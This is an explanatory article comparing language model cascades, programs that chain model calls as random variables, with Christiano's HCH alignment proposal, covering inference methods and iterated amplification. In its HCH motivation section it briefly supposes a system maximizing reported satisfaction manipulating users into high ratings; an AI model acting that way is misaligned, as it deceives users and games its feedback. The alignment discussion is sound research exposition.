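# Language Model Cascades and Their Resemblance to Humans Consulting HCH

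## What are language model cascades and Humans Consulting HCH?

A language model cascade is a program that calls a language model, usually several times, and treats each output as a random variable. Researchers at Google proposed cascades in 2022 as a common notation for the many ways of prompting and chaining language models then in use. Humans Consulting HCH, or HCH, is an idealized procedure in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult copies in the same way. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), defined HCH in 2016 as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgment.

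Language model cascades and Humans Consulting HCH look similar on paper. In both, one answerer can break up a question, send the parts as text to other answerers, and write its own answer once theirs come back. The other answerers can be copies of the first. But the similarity is easy to overstate, and the Google researchers didn't make the comparison themselves.

### Language models, prompts and sampling

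A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It is a conditional distribution over strings, $p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Training adjusts these numbers to give high probability to the text that actually comes next in a very large collection of documents. After training, the weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

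The model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a fragment of text that is usually a bit shorter than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

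$$P(\text{next token} = i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Sampling means drawing one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the text before it. For example, if a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and then gives a full stop 0.8, the string "Paris." has probability 0.72.

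The number $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user picks. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. The top token has a probability of about 0.67 at temperature 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always outputs the most likely token, and the limit is called greedy decoding. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, trace the idea of predicting the next word from the preceding ones back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, so it is much older than the systems that now use it. At any ordinary temperature, the same prompt can produce a different answer every time.

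The context is the text a model can read during one call, namely the prompt and the model's output so far. Krishnamurthy gives about 100,000 tokens as a typical limit. Text outside the context has no effect on the output, so two calls to the same model share only their weights. For the second call to use the first call's output, a person or program has to copy that output into the second prompt.

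A prompt can also include a few solved examples before the new question. This is called few-shot prompting, and it changes the distribution from $p(A \mid Q, \theta)$ to $p(A \mid Q, D, \theta)$, where $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $D$ the set of examples and $\theta$ the model's weights. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on $D$, which replaces $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so one model can do many tasks in the same program, with a different prompt for each.

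By early 2022, researchers had started prompting language models for reasoning as well as answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples show worked reasoning before each answer, and the model then writes out its own reasoning before answering the new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 56.9% of the grade-school math word problems in the GSM8K benchmark when given eight such examples, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only answers.

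The content of the reasoning seems to matter, not just its length. When Wei and colleagues had models output a row of dots instead of reasoning, accuracy was about the same as when the models gave only an answer. It was also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer. So the answer seems to depend on the intermediate text, and a notation for prompting methods needs a place for that text.

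Few-shot chain-of-thought examples have become somewhat less useful because many models now write out their steps unprompted. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a model specialized for mathematics, on GSM8K problems. It solved 83.8% when given only the question and at most 74.2% with human-written examples. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, did better with examples than without (up to 80.3% against 67.3%), although the single phrase "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 81.4%. The comparison covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all from 2024, on one benchmark, so it provides little direct evidence about today's largest systems. It does suggest that models now learn in training to write the intermediate steps that examples used to elicit.

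### Language model cascades

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, use the term for any probabilistic program with string-valued random variables drawn from a language model. A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also draw random values (sample) and fix some values as known (observe). Chain of thought makes the simplest interesting case. The program draws a thought $T$ given the question, then draws an answer given both the question and the thought, so that

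$$p(A, T \mid Q) = p(T \mid Q)\, p(A \mid T, Q).$$

Each factor on the right is one call to the model, with whatever follows the bar included in the prompt. A longer program might call the model again to judge whether the reasoning is sound, send an arithmetic step to a calculator, or loop until some call returns "yes".

Within about a year, various groups had published scratchpads, chain of thought, learned verifiers, a self-training method called STaR, a scheme that alternates between selecting facts and drawing inferences from them, and several ways of connecting models to tools, each with its own terms and diagrams. Dohan and colleagues wrote what they call a position paper to unify this work, arguing that all of these techniques are programs of one type. They hope that a shared framework will lead to general-purpose methods for drawing inferences, tuning parameters and choosing prompts.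 The paper is more a proposal than a result, since the only inference method they tried was rejection sampling, which amounts to running the program many times and discarding the runs that fail a test.

The word "cascade" has another meaning in the same literature. *Language Model Cascades: Token-level uncertainty and beyond* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a way of saving money. A small, cheap model handles each input first, and a deferral rule decides whether to keep its answer or pass the input on to a large, expensive model. If the small model costs 1 unit per input, the large one costs 10, and the rule defers a fifth of the inputs, the average cost is $1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 3$ units instead of 10. The hard part is choosing the rule, because a model's confidence in a long string is difficult to summarize in one number.

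This cost-saving sense is older. Gupta and colleagues cite uses of it in computer vision going back to 2001, whereas Dohan and colleagues, on the project page for *Language Model Cascades*, write that they coined their term for programs that chain models together. The two senses are easy to confuse because both groups worked at Google Research, both titles begin with the same three words, and Gupta and colleagues list *Language Model Cascades* among examples of their own kind of cascade. A cost-saving cascade could be written as a program in Dohan and colleagues' sense (two calls with an if-statement between them), but most of their programs don't involve deferring from a cheap model to an expensive one. From here on, "cascade" means the probabilistic program.

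### Humans Consulting HCH

Christiano defines Humans Consulting HCH (HCH) using a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine.

In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. If someone asks Hugh whether a town should replace its bridge, he might ask the machine what condition the bridge is in and, separately, what a ferry would cost. Each question in effect goes to another Hugh, who can answer it directly or split it further. The process forms a tree with Hugh at every node, and no single Hugh needs to keep the whole problem in mind. The name is also recursive, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an acronym that Christiano credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

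The motivation for HCH comes from AI alignment, much of which consists of specifying what an AI system should aim at. People's quick reactions make a poor target, because a capable system can learn to produce the reactions without the things that were supposed to cause them. For instance, a system that maximizes users' reported satisfaction may manipulate users into giving high ratings. A better target is the judgment a person would reach with plenty of time and help, but that description is too vague for a designer to check a system against.

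HCH defines "a human's enlightened judgment" using only a person and a rule for consulting copies of that person. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano calls it his best way to precisely specify that judgment, but immediately adds that it has many problems. Nobody can build HCH because it requires perfect imitations of a person at every level. Christiano treats it as an ideal and lists variants that replace the perfect imitation with something realizable, such as a trained predictor.

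People write cascades to run them and get answers, whereas HCH is a standard for judging the answers of other systems. Someone who thinks HCH is a bad standard disagrees about what good judgment consists of, and benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement.

### Iterated amplification

The practical proposal that goes with HCH is iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a human expert $H$ and a model $X$ that knows nothing. The expert takes a question, poses a series of subquestions to copies of $X$, reads the subanswers and writes a final answer. They call this combined system $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. They then train $X$ to predict the combined system's answers, put the improved $X$ back in the helper's role, and repeat. (*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) shortens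 the operator to $\text{Amp}(M)$ and uses the name "imitative amplification" for training $M$ to imitate it.)

At first, $X$'s subanswers are noise, so the expert does all the work. Once $X$ can answer easy questions, the expert can combine those answers to answer slightly harder ones, which $X$ learns next. If all goes well, $X$ eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of $H$, which is roughly what HCH describes.

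Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the human and did all the work of splitting problems into subproblems. The whole approach assumes that people can usefully decompose real tasks, which Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't test.

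Iterated amplification also differs from cascades in a way that is easy to miss because both are described in terms of subquestions. A cascade breaks the question down every time it runs, whereas iterated amplification does so only to produce training data. The finished model answers in one go and may reach its answer in a way that looks nothing like the expert's.

### How the two are connected

Christiano first published the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016 and reposted it in November 2018, a month after the iterated amplification paper came out. Chain-of-thought prompting dates from January 2022. The cascades paper appeared in July 2022 at the *Beyond Bayes: Paths Towards Universal Reasoning Systems* workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Baltimore.

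Dohan and colleagues do not mention HCH or iterated amplification, but their paper has two links to that literature. They cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, for the suggestion that making hidden variables explicit could make advanced AI safer and easier to interpret. The citation does not concern recursion. They also thank eleven people for discussions, including Andreas Stuhlmüller. He worked at Ought, a research organisation that studied how to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones, but he had also worked on probabilistic programming languages, so the discussions may have been about that.

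This is evidence that the two groups were in contact, but not that HCH shaped the paper. The comparison has to draw on two separate bodies of writing.

People interested in decomposition were writing similar programs by then. In October 2022, Ought released ICE, a Python library for "compositional language model programs", along with a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer* (Ought, 2022). Factored cognition is Ought's name for this kind of decomposition.

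How closely a language model cascade resembles HCH depends on five things. The first is who chooses the calls. Hugh decides what to ask at every node, whereas a programmer may have fixed a cascade's calls before any question arrives. The second is whether a perfect copy of one person or a prompted language model answers them. The third is whether the recursion ends. Nothing in the definition of HCH stops Hugh from passing his question along unchanged forever, and a program that did the same would never return. The fourth is what the process can compute, since a deep tree of small steps might solve problems that a short chain can't. The fifth is trust. Christiano hoped HCH would inherit the judgment of a prudent person, but a cascade includes such a person only if someone adds one.

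## How does a program made of model calls define a probability distribution over strings?

A cascade is a program of model calls, and running it twice on the same question may produce two different answers. Over a million runs, the share that produced each answer would be close to the probability the program assigns to that answer. The program therefore defines a distribution over strings, even though nobody writes that distribution out.

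The idea is older than large language models. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, explain it for Church, a programming language with built-in random choices. A Church program specifies a distribution over computations, and the probability of a result is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that end in it. (If some runs never end, the probabilities of the results can add up to less than one, which becomes a real worry once programs call themselves.)

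### The question-thought-answer program

The chain-of-thought cascade has four lines in plain pseudocode:

```
question = the user's question
thought  = sample(model, question)
answer   = sample(model, question, thought)
return answer
```

Suppose the user asks how many rolls are left if a baker has three boxes of four rolls and sells three rolls. The second line puts this question into a prompt with a few solved examples, and the model writes text until it reaches a stopping point. This text, the thought, might be "12 rolls minus 3". The third line builds a new prompt from the question and the thought, and the model writes an answer, perhaps "9". The last line returns only the answer.

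In the Python version by Dohan and colleagues, each sampling line uses the keyword `yield` to pause the program and send a request to separate code. The request contains a unique name for the variable, such as "thought", and the strings that the model should read. The separate code returns a string, and the program continues. The string usually comes from the model, but it can also be a value that the user fixed beforehand or one saved from an earlier run. A programmer can therefore change how the program runs without editing it.

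A trace records one run of the program, including each variable's name, the string it took and the probability the model gave that string. If the model gave "12 rolls minus 3" a probability of 0.35 and then gave "9" a probability of 1, the run has probability $0.35 \times 1 = 0.35$. Running the program from top to bottom, so that it draws each string only after the strings it depends on, is called ancestral sampling or forward sampling.

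When the program observes a variable instead of drawing it, it takes the value as given and multiplies the weight of the run by the probability that the model assigns to that value. The question is observed, since the user supplies it. A user who knows that 9 is right and wants to see reasoning that leads there can observe the answer as well. A run then keeps its full weight if its thought makes "9" certain and drops out if its thought makes "9" impossible. Statisticians call the distribution before an observation the prior and the distribution after it the posterior.

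HCH has a counterpart to sampling but none to observing. Hugh can ask questions, read the replies and write an answer, but Christiano's definition includes no step that discards the cases in which his answer fails a later check. If Hugh wants a check, he has to ask another copy for one and decide what to do with the reply.

A program that asks the model the same question twice makes two separate draws, which may give different answers. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a function that randomly assigns people an eye colour, so that Bob's eyes can be blue on one call and brown on the next. Church has an operator that prevents this by storing the first result for each input and returning it on every later call. A cascade needs something similar if it's supposed to treat the model's answer as fixed.

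### Summing over the thoughts

The program returns an answer without its thought, so the probability of an answer has to count every thought that could have led to it:

$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_T p(A \mid T, Q)\, p(T \mid Q).$$

Suppose the model can write only three thoughts about the baker's rolls. With probability 0.40 it miscounts the rolls as 11 and subtracts 3, which gives 8. With probability 0.35 it works out $12 - 3 = 9$. With probability 0.25 it takes all three rolls from one box and adds up what remains, $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$. If each thought settles the answer completely, then

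$$p(8 \mid Q) = 0.40, \qquad p(9 \mid Q) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.$$

The likeliest single thought gives 8, but the likeliest answer is 9, because two different routes lead there.

With a real model, it is infeasible to sum over every possible string. Dohan and colleagues write that the most common shortcut was to look for the most likely thought with beam search, which extends several promising partial strings side by side, and then to answer from that thought alone. In the example, this method always returns 8 if the search succeeds.

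*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that samples many thoughts instead of one, at ordinary temperature, continues each to an answer, and returns the most common answer. It beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on all four language models in the experiments. In the baker example, the most common answer is 9 about 68% of the time with five runs and about 85% of the time with 25 runs.

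Counting answers this way gives a Monte Carlo estimate of $p(A \mid Q)$, an estimate from random samples. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) states this interpretation explicitly and tests it. As the number of samples grew, the winner of the vote matched the model's most probable answer in nearly every case. That answer isn't always correct, though. If both routes to 9 had been mistaken, more samples would only have made the vote more certain to pick the wrong answer.

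Voting also requires that different samples can give the same answer. Dohan and colleagues say in a footnote that voting is practical because most standard benchmarks have answers of only a couple of words. If a town asked whether to replace its bridge and got 25 essays back, no two would be identical, so each would get one vote. HCH is meant for questions like this, so a cascade that imitates it needs another way to combine its samples, such as a further model call that reads them all.

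### Conditioning on a verifier

A verifier is a model call that judges whether a thought is sound. The program then observes the verdict, fixing it at "correct", and this shifts probability towards thoughts that the verifier would approve. For reasoning in $N$ steps, with a thought $T_t$ and a verdict $V_t$ at each step $t$, Dohan and colleagues give

$$p(A \mid Q, V_{1:N}=1) \propto \sum_{T_{1:N}} \left[\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(T_t \mid T_{1:t-1}, Q)\; p(V_t = 1 \mid T_{1:t}, Q)\right] p(A \mid T_{1:N}, Q).$$

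Here $T_{1:t}$ stands for all the thoughts up to step $t$, and $V_t = 1$ means the verifier approved step $t$. Inside the brackets, each thought contributes its own probability times the probability that the verifier approves it. The sign $\propto$ means the right-hand side must still be divided by its sum over all answers so that the probabilities add up to one.

One step is enough to show the effect. Suppose 30% of the model's thoughts are sound, and the verifier passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 thoughts, 27 are sound and pass, and 14 are unsound and pass. So the verifier passes 41 thoughts, and the chance that one of them is sound is

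$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66.$$

Conditioning on the verifier's approval more than doubles the share of sound thoughts, but a third of the thoughts that pass are still unsound. Most of the possible improvement would come from reducing false passes. Passing every sound thought would raise the share of sound thoughts only to 0.68, while passing 5% of unsound thoughts instead of 20% would raise it to 0.89.

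Errors also build up over several steps. If five independent steps each behave like the one above, the chance that all five approved steps are sound is only about $0.66^5$, or 12%, compared with $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%, without a verifier.

Dohan and colleagues suggest that the verifier could write its criticism in ordinary language rather than answer yes or no. The program then observes a particular sentence, such as one stating that the reasoning and solution are correct, and uses the model's probability for that sentence as the weight. They also describe a simpler use of the same score, which is to generate several answers, rank them by how likely the verifier is to approve each, and keep the top one. Ranking differs from sampling from the posterior because it always picks the answer with the highest score. If the verifier misses certain errors, generating more candidates makes it more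 likely that one of them contains such an error.

### Training, fact selection and tools as programs

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) trains a model on its own reasoning. It starts with a small set of questions with worked thoughts and answers, and a larger set with only questions and answers, which are easier to collect. The model first trains on the small set. For each question in the larger set, STaR then samples thoughts and answers from the model until an answer is correct, and keeps the thought that led to it. If no sampled answer is correct, STaR shows the model the correct answer and prompts it for a thought that would lead to it. Finally, the model trains on the collected thoughts.

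Dohan and colleagues interpret STaR as an approximate form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model when some data is missing. The method alternates between filling in the missing values using the current parameters (the E step) and refitting the parameters to the completed data (the M step). In STaR, the missing values are the thoughts. Sampling thoughts until one leads to the correct answer is rejection sampling from the posterior over thoughts given the answer. In the baker example, it would keep the $12 - 3$ thought in 58% of cases ($0.35/0.60$), the box-by-box thought in 42%, and never the miscount. STaR is approximate because it uses only the thoughts it samples, whereas exact expectation-maximization would weigh every possible thought.

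The interpretation also makes clear a weakness in STaR, which conditions on the answer but not on whether the reasoning is sound. A thought like "three boxes, three sold, and three times three is nine" would therefore pass. Dohan and colleagues note that models sometimes reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which is part of their case for verifiers.

They hoped that restating STaR in these terms would let the same tuning method apply to other cascades, but they didn't try it. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) went further with an algorithm that tries to raise $p(A \mid Q)$ itself, the sum over all thoughts. The algorithm stores one thought for each training question. At every update it samples a new candidate, swaps it in if it reaches the right answer, and trains the model on whichever thought is now stored. The estimate is good as long as the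 stored thoughts keep up with the changing weights.

Selection-inference splits each reasoning step into two calls. One call reads the question and a list of facts and picks out a few. The other reads only those few, without the question, and writes an inference from them. Dohan and colleagues write this as a loop of at most five rounds, with a further call after each round that decides whether to stop. Because the model's output determines the number of rounds, the number of variables differs between runs. A fixed diagram can't show this, which is one reason to use a program. The call that writes the inference is much like a copy of Hugh who receives only a subquestion.

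Tool use fits in easily. If the model writes "12 - 3" and the program passes this to a calculator, the result is another string in the trace, and the calculator acts as a distribution that puts all its probability on one value. A web browser is harder to treat this way, since the program can fetch a page but can't calculate how probable that page was. For such cases, Dohan and colleagues point to simulation-based inference, a family of methods for processes that one can run but whose probabilities one can't compute.

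### The Twenty Questions experiment

The only experiment in the cascades paper is a guessing game from a public collection of language model tasks, played by two copies of the same model. One copy, Alice, knows a concept, such as "apple", and the other, Bob, has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The program starts each of Bob's turns with the words "Is the concept" and lets the model complete the question. Alice's reply comes from a second prompt that includes the concept. If her reply names the concept, the program replaces the name with the word "concept" so that the reply doesn't give away the answer.

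Dohan and colleagues used 40 concepts, ranging from "cow" to "positive sum game", and sampled 50 conversations for each at temperature 1.0 with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Bob could ask at most ten questions, although the game is called Twenty Questions. The program rejected a conversation as soon as Bob wrote something that wasn't a question, and counted it as a success if the concept appeared in one of his questions.

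"Language Model Cascades" reports that the model solved 29% of the tasks, but its appendix lists 11 solved concepts out of 40, which is 27.5%. Twelve would be 30%, so 29% can't be a share of the concepts. It may be a share of the conversations, but the paper doesn't explain the figure or state how many of a concept's 50 conversations had to succeed for the concept to count as solved.

The sample conversations are more informative than the percentage. Bob won the round for "love" by asking "Is the concept an abstract concept such as love or happiness?", which happened to contain the right word. In a round he lost, the concept was "television", and Alice answered yes when he asked whether it was a game. Bob then asked several questions about board games and Monopoly. These were reasonable given the conversation so far, but an earlier call had put a false answer into his context and no part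 of the program checked it.

The game was supposed to show more than forward sampling. Dohan and colleagues point out that choosing good questions is an inference problem, in which one conditions on Alice saying yes as early as possible and infers which questions Bob would have asked. Instead of doing this inference, they ran the program forwards, discarded malformed conversations and counted successes, with no other method for comparison. Their project page lists sequential Monte Carlo and variational inference among the strategies that the framework makes easy, but the paper evaluates neither. The experiment therefore shows that one can write and run such a program, but not that treating it as a distribution improves the answers.

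### Why inference over strings is hard

Sampling from a cascade is easy, since one just runs it, but conditioning it is difficult. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ strings of twenty tokens, so summing over all possible thoughts is infeasible even when every thought is a single short sentence.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, state the problem in a general form. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for a string $x$, and let $\Phi(x)$ be a non-negative score for how well $x$ meets the requirements. The target is

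$$g(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, \Phi(x), \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, \Phi(y).$$

If $\Phi$ is 1 for acceptable strings and 0 for all others, $Z$ is the share of samples that pass, and rejection sampling needs $1/Z$ attempts on average per accepted string. The verifier above passed 41% of thoughts, so one accepted thought takes about 2.4 attempts. If every step must pass at that rate, a five-step program needs about 86 runs for one accepted result, and a ten-step program needs about 7,400.

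One way to enforce the requirements is to block, as the model writes, any token that would break a rule. This guarantees that the rule holds, but the resulting distribution can differ from the model's distribution over replies that satisfy the rule. Suppose a reply has to be shorter than ten words. The model starts its reply with "Although" 90% of the time, and only 1% of those replies are short enough. It starts with "Yes" 10% of the time, and all of those replies are short enough. Among the replies that satisfy the rule, 92% start with "Yes" ($0.1/0.109$). But "Although" doesn't break the rule by itself, so a token-by-token filter still lets the model start with it 90% of the time, then has to force most of those replies to end early.

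Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't work well on text either. It starts from one sample and repeatedly proposes a change, which it accepts or rejects depending on the probabilities. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) attributes the difficulty to good strings being far apart, which makes it hard to design changes that lead from one to another. Running a long chain for every new input may also be too slow.

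The same work trains a model to do the inference. It treats the chain of thought as a hidden variable and fine-tunes the model to sample thoughts in proportion to their posterior probability, using a training objective from generative flow networks. Dohan and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for future work, training a language model to fill in a program's unknown variables. This shifts computation from each question to the training run, but users must trust that the training succeeded.

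### Sequential Monte Carlo

Other work tried to reduce the computation needed for sampling without changing the model's weights. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) introduced LLaMPPL, a Python framework in which a programmer specifies how to extend a partial text and how to score the extension. The framework then works on many partial texts, called particles, at once.

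The program extends every particle by a token, a word or a longer piece, and multiplies the particle's weight by the score for the new piece. Then it resamples, drawing a new set of particles from the old set in proportion to their weights, so that high-weight texts turn into several copies and low-weight ones disappear. It resets all the weights to be equal and repeats both steps. With enough particles, and under mild conditions, the result converges on the target distribution. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model writes the LLaMPPL programs itself, gives an example of a particle disappearing. The program forces the word "Glasgow" to follow "The year begins", the model gives that word a very low probability, and the next resampling removes the particle.

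Importance sampling is the same procedure without the resampling. The program runs every particle to the end, multiplies each particle's weights together, and picks one result with probability proportional to its total weight. This wastes computation on particles whose weights become very low early on, which resampling would tend to drop.

Loula and colleagues tested sequential Monte Carlo on generating Python code for data science, translating questions into database queries, inferring goals and designing molecules. Small open models using this method did better than models more than eight times larger. The method also did better than approaches that apply the requirements only at the end, with between a fifth and a tenth as many particles. Loula and colleagues also estimated how far each method's output was from the target $g$, and the most accurate methods were the closest to it. This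 supports the probabilistic view better than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the gains come from approximating the posterior and not just from making more attempts. However, software can evaluate the requirements in all four tasks, which isn't true of most questions people would want to ask Hugh.

LLaMPPL and the system by Loula and colleagues steer the model token by token within a single call. Cascades have several calls, and inference has to update the probabilities of earlier calls' outputs based on later ones.

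### Reusing the probabilities inside one call

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) saves model calls on tasks in which the model answers by writing a short program that the computer then runs. Ordinary sampling throws away the next-token probabilities once it has picked a token. Garg and colleagues keep them for the digits and operators in the code, and treat those positions as random variables.

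In one example, the model is asked to add the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime. It writes code that returns `0 + 2`, which is wrong because zero isn't positive. The method keeps the rest of the code and resamples the 0 from the probabilities the model gave at that position. One variant may well be `2 + 2`, which is right. Resampling runs on a CPU and needs no further model call, so the program can produce many variants with little computation and pass them all to a verifier.

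The shortcut assumes that later tokens don't depend on the redrawn one. This can't be strictly true, since a model that had written 2 in that place might have continued differently. Garg and colleagues prove that their samples converge to the model's real distribution if the assumption holds, and argue from experiments that it holds well enough to be useful. They limit the method to components that fit into a single token, because computing the probabilities of longer ones is #P-hard, and no efficient algorithm is known for #P-hard problems. With Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose by up to 7% on benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, code understanding and turning charts into code, with no additional calls to the model.

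### Inference across several calls

The closest successor to the cascades paper appeared at the same conference in 2026. Mandel, Baudart and colleagues (2026), in *PPDL*, describe a language for programs that make several model and tool calls, with sampling as in a cascade and a `factor` statement that raises or lowers the weight of a run. The programmer can run the same program with majority voting, importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo. They call it the first probabilistic programming language for flows of model calls, but they do not cite *Language Model Cascades*. The claim to be first is hard to accept, because the 2022 paper had already described such a language with sampling and observation. They add a formal definition of what these programs compute and an empirical comparison of inference methods.

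In one of their examples, voting would have returned the wrong answer. The task is to write a function for the $n$th centred hexagonal number, which is $1 + 3n(n-1)$. The program prompts a model for a plan, scores the plan with another model call, prompts for code, and scores the code with a tool that checks for errors and warnings. Of five runs, three produced the same wrong formula, one produced another wrong formula and one was right. After weighting, the correct run had a probability of 0.99988.

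Scores can mislead, as majorities can. Mandel and colleagues compared the methods on five benchmarks with six models, using five particles each. The table shows four of the results, as percentages of problems solved. MBPP contains short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench contains competitive programming problems. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of the five runs was correct, which is the highest percentage that choosing between the runs could achieve.

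| Benchmark and model | One run | Majority vote | Importance sampling | Sequential Monte Carlo | Any of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Granite 4 Small | 83.8 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama 4 Maverick | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |
| MBPP, Granite 4 Small | 69.7 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b | 20.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 40.2 |

Weighting helped a weaker model a good deal and made almost no difference to one already near the maximum score. On the Python exercises, voting had no effect, as expected, since two correct programs rarely match character for character. In the last row, all three methods did worse than a single run, and importance sampling solved fewer than half as many problems, so the scores must have favoured wrong programs over right ones. Voting may have done worse for a simpler reason. In the hexagonal example,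 the program returns an empty string if it finds no code in the model's output. If the benchmark program does the same, failed runs all return the same string, which wins the vote.

Scores are more reliable when a proof checker supplies them. Mandel and colleagues also wrote a program that proves theorems in Rocq, a proof checker. The model writes a proof, Rocq reports the errors, and the model tries to fix them. They ran the program on 244 problems, from simple algebra to olympiad level, with a limit of one million tokens per problem. A single particle that kept retrying solved 72.7 problems on average over three runs. Forty independent particles solved 87.7 within the same limit. Forty particles with resampling, which used the number of errors to decide which attempts to continue, solved 95.0. With only five particles, resampling added two problems, which is within the variation between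 runs.

Both systems require a program that someone has already written. Dohan and colleagues mention searching for the program as a possible next step. *BayesFlow* (2026) applies the same extend, score and resample procedure to partial workflows, so its particles are unfinished programs instead of unfinished answers.

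## What does HCH specify?

Someone has to write a cascade before it can run, and all the inference methods above start from a finished program. HCH has no such program. Christiano specifies who answers each question and what help that person has, and the person decides everything else by choosing what to ask.

### The definition as an equation

Let $H^{M}(Q)$ be the answer that Hugh gives to a question $Q$ when he can put questions to a machine $M$. Christiano's definition then comes down to one condition, which has to hold for every question:

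$$\mathrm{HCH}(Q) = H^{\mathrm{HCH}}(Q).$$

If Hugh might answer the same question differently on different occasions, each side is a distribution over answers, as with a cascade.

HCH appears on both sides of its defining equation, so it is a fixed point. The factorial function is also defined in terms of itself, $n! = n \times (n-1)!$, but a separate rule, $0! = 1$, ends the recursion. HCH has no such rule, so its recursion ends only where Hugh answers a question without asking anything. If some chain of questions never ends, the equation can have several solutions.

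The equation also doesn't specify the person, his tools or how long he has to think. Rafael Harth, in a comment under Christiano's post, points out that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, the person and the time each copy has to think. Time also has to stop for a copy while the copies below him work, or he would spend his hour waiting. Christiano's earlier notion of "considered judgment", which *Epistemology of HCH* quotes, gave the person a few days, the usual tools (programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle that returns his considered judgment on any other question. The same equation describes a person with three days and a laptop and one with fifteen minutes and a text box, though they are very different nodes.

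### A small tree

Suppose someone asks HCH whether 391 is prime. The top copy of Hugh remembers that a composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Since $20^2 = 400$, he only has to try the primes up to 19, so he asks the machine what they are. The copy who gets this question answers from memory: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

The top copy then asks eight more questions, one per prime, such as "Does 2 divide 391?" Seven copies find a remainder and answer no. The copy given 17 reports that $17 \times 23 = 391$, and the top copy uses this to answer that 391 isn't prime. If the copy given 17 had found the division hard, he could have asked one copy for $17 \times 20$ and then another for $391 - 340$, and noticed that the result, 51, is three times 17.

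The tree has ten copies, and the eight who did the dividing didn't need to know why anyone cared about 391. This makes the scheme attractive, but it also lets errors through. If the copy given 17 makes a mistake and reports a remainder, the top copy gets eight noes and concludes that 391 is prime. A mistaken yes would be easy to catch by multiplying two small numbers, but a mistaken no looks the same as a correct one. If each copy independently gets his part right 99% of the time, the chance that all ten do is about 90%.

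### Versions that someone could build

Christiano gives three variants, each with a different substitute for the perfect imitation of Hugh.

One variant uses a prediction algorithm $P$, such as a trained model. He defines $\mathrm{HCH}^P$ as $P$'s prediction of what a person would say after consulting $\mathrm{HCH}^P$. With $P[\cdot]$ for $P$'s prediction of whatever is in the brackets,

$$\mathrm{HCH}^P(Q) = P\big[H^{\mathrm{HCH}^P}(Q)\big].$$

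This is easy to confuse with $P[\mathrm{HCH}(Q)]$, which is $P$'s prediction of the ideal tree's answer. Suppose $P$ has memorized a table of primes but is bad at division. $P$ can use the table to predict that the ideal tree would answer "composite" for 391. In $\mathrm{HCH}^P$, however, the person gets his help from $P$. He asks whether 17 divides 391, $P$ wrongly outputs "no", and he concludes that 391 is prime. "Prime" is then the correct prediction of what that person says.

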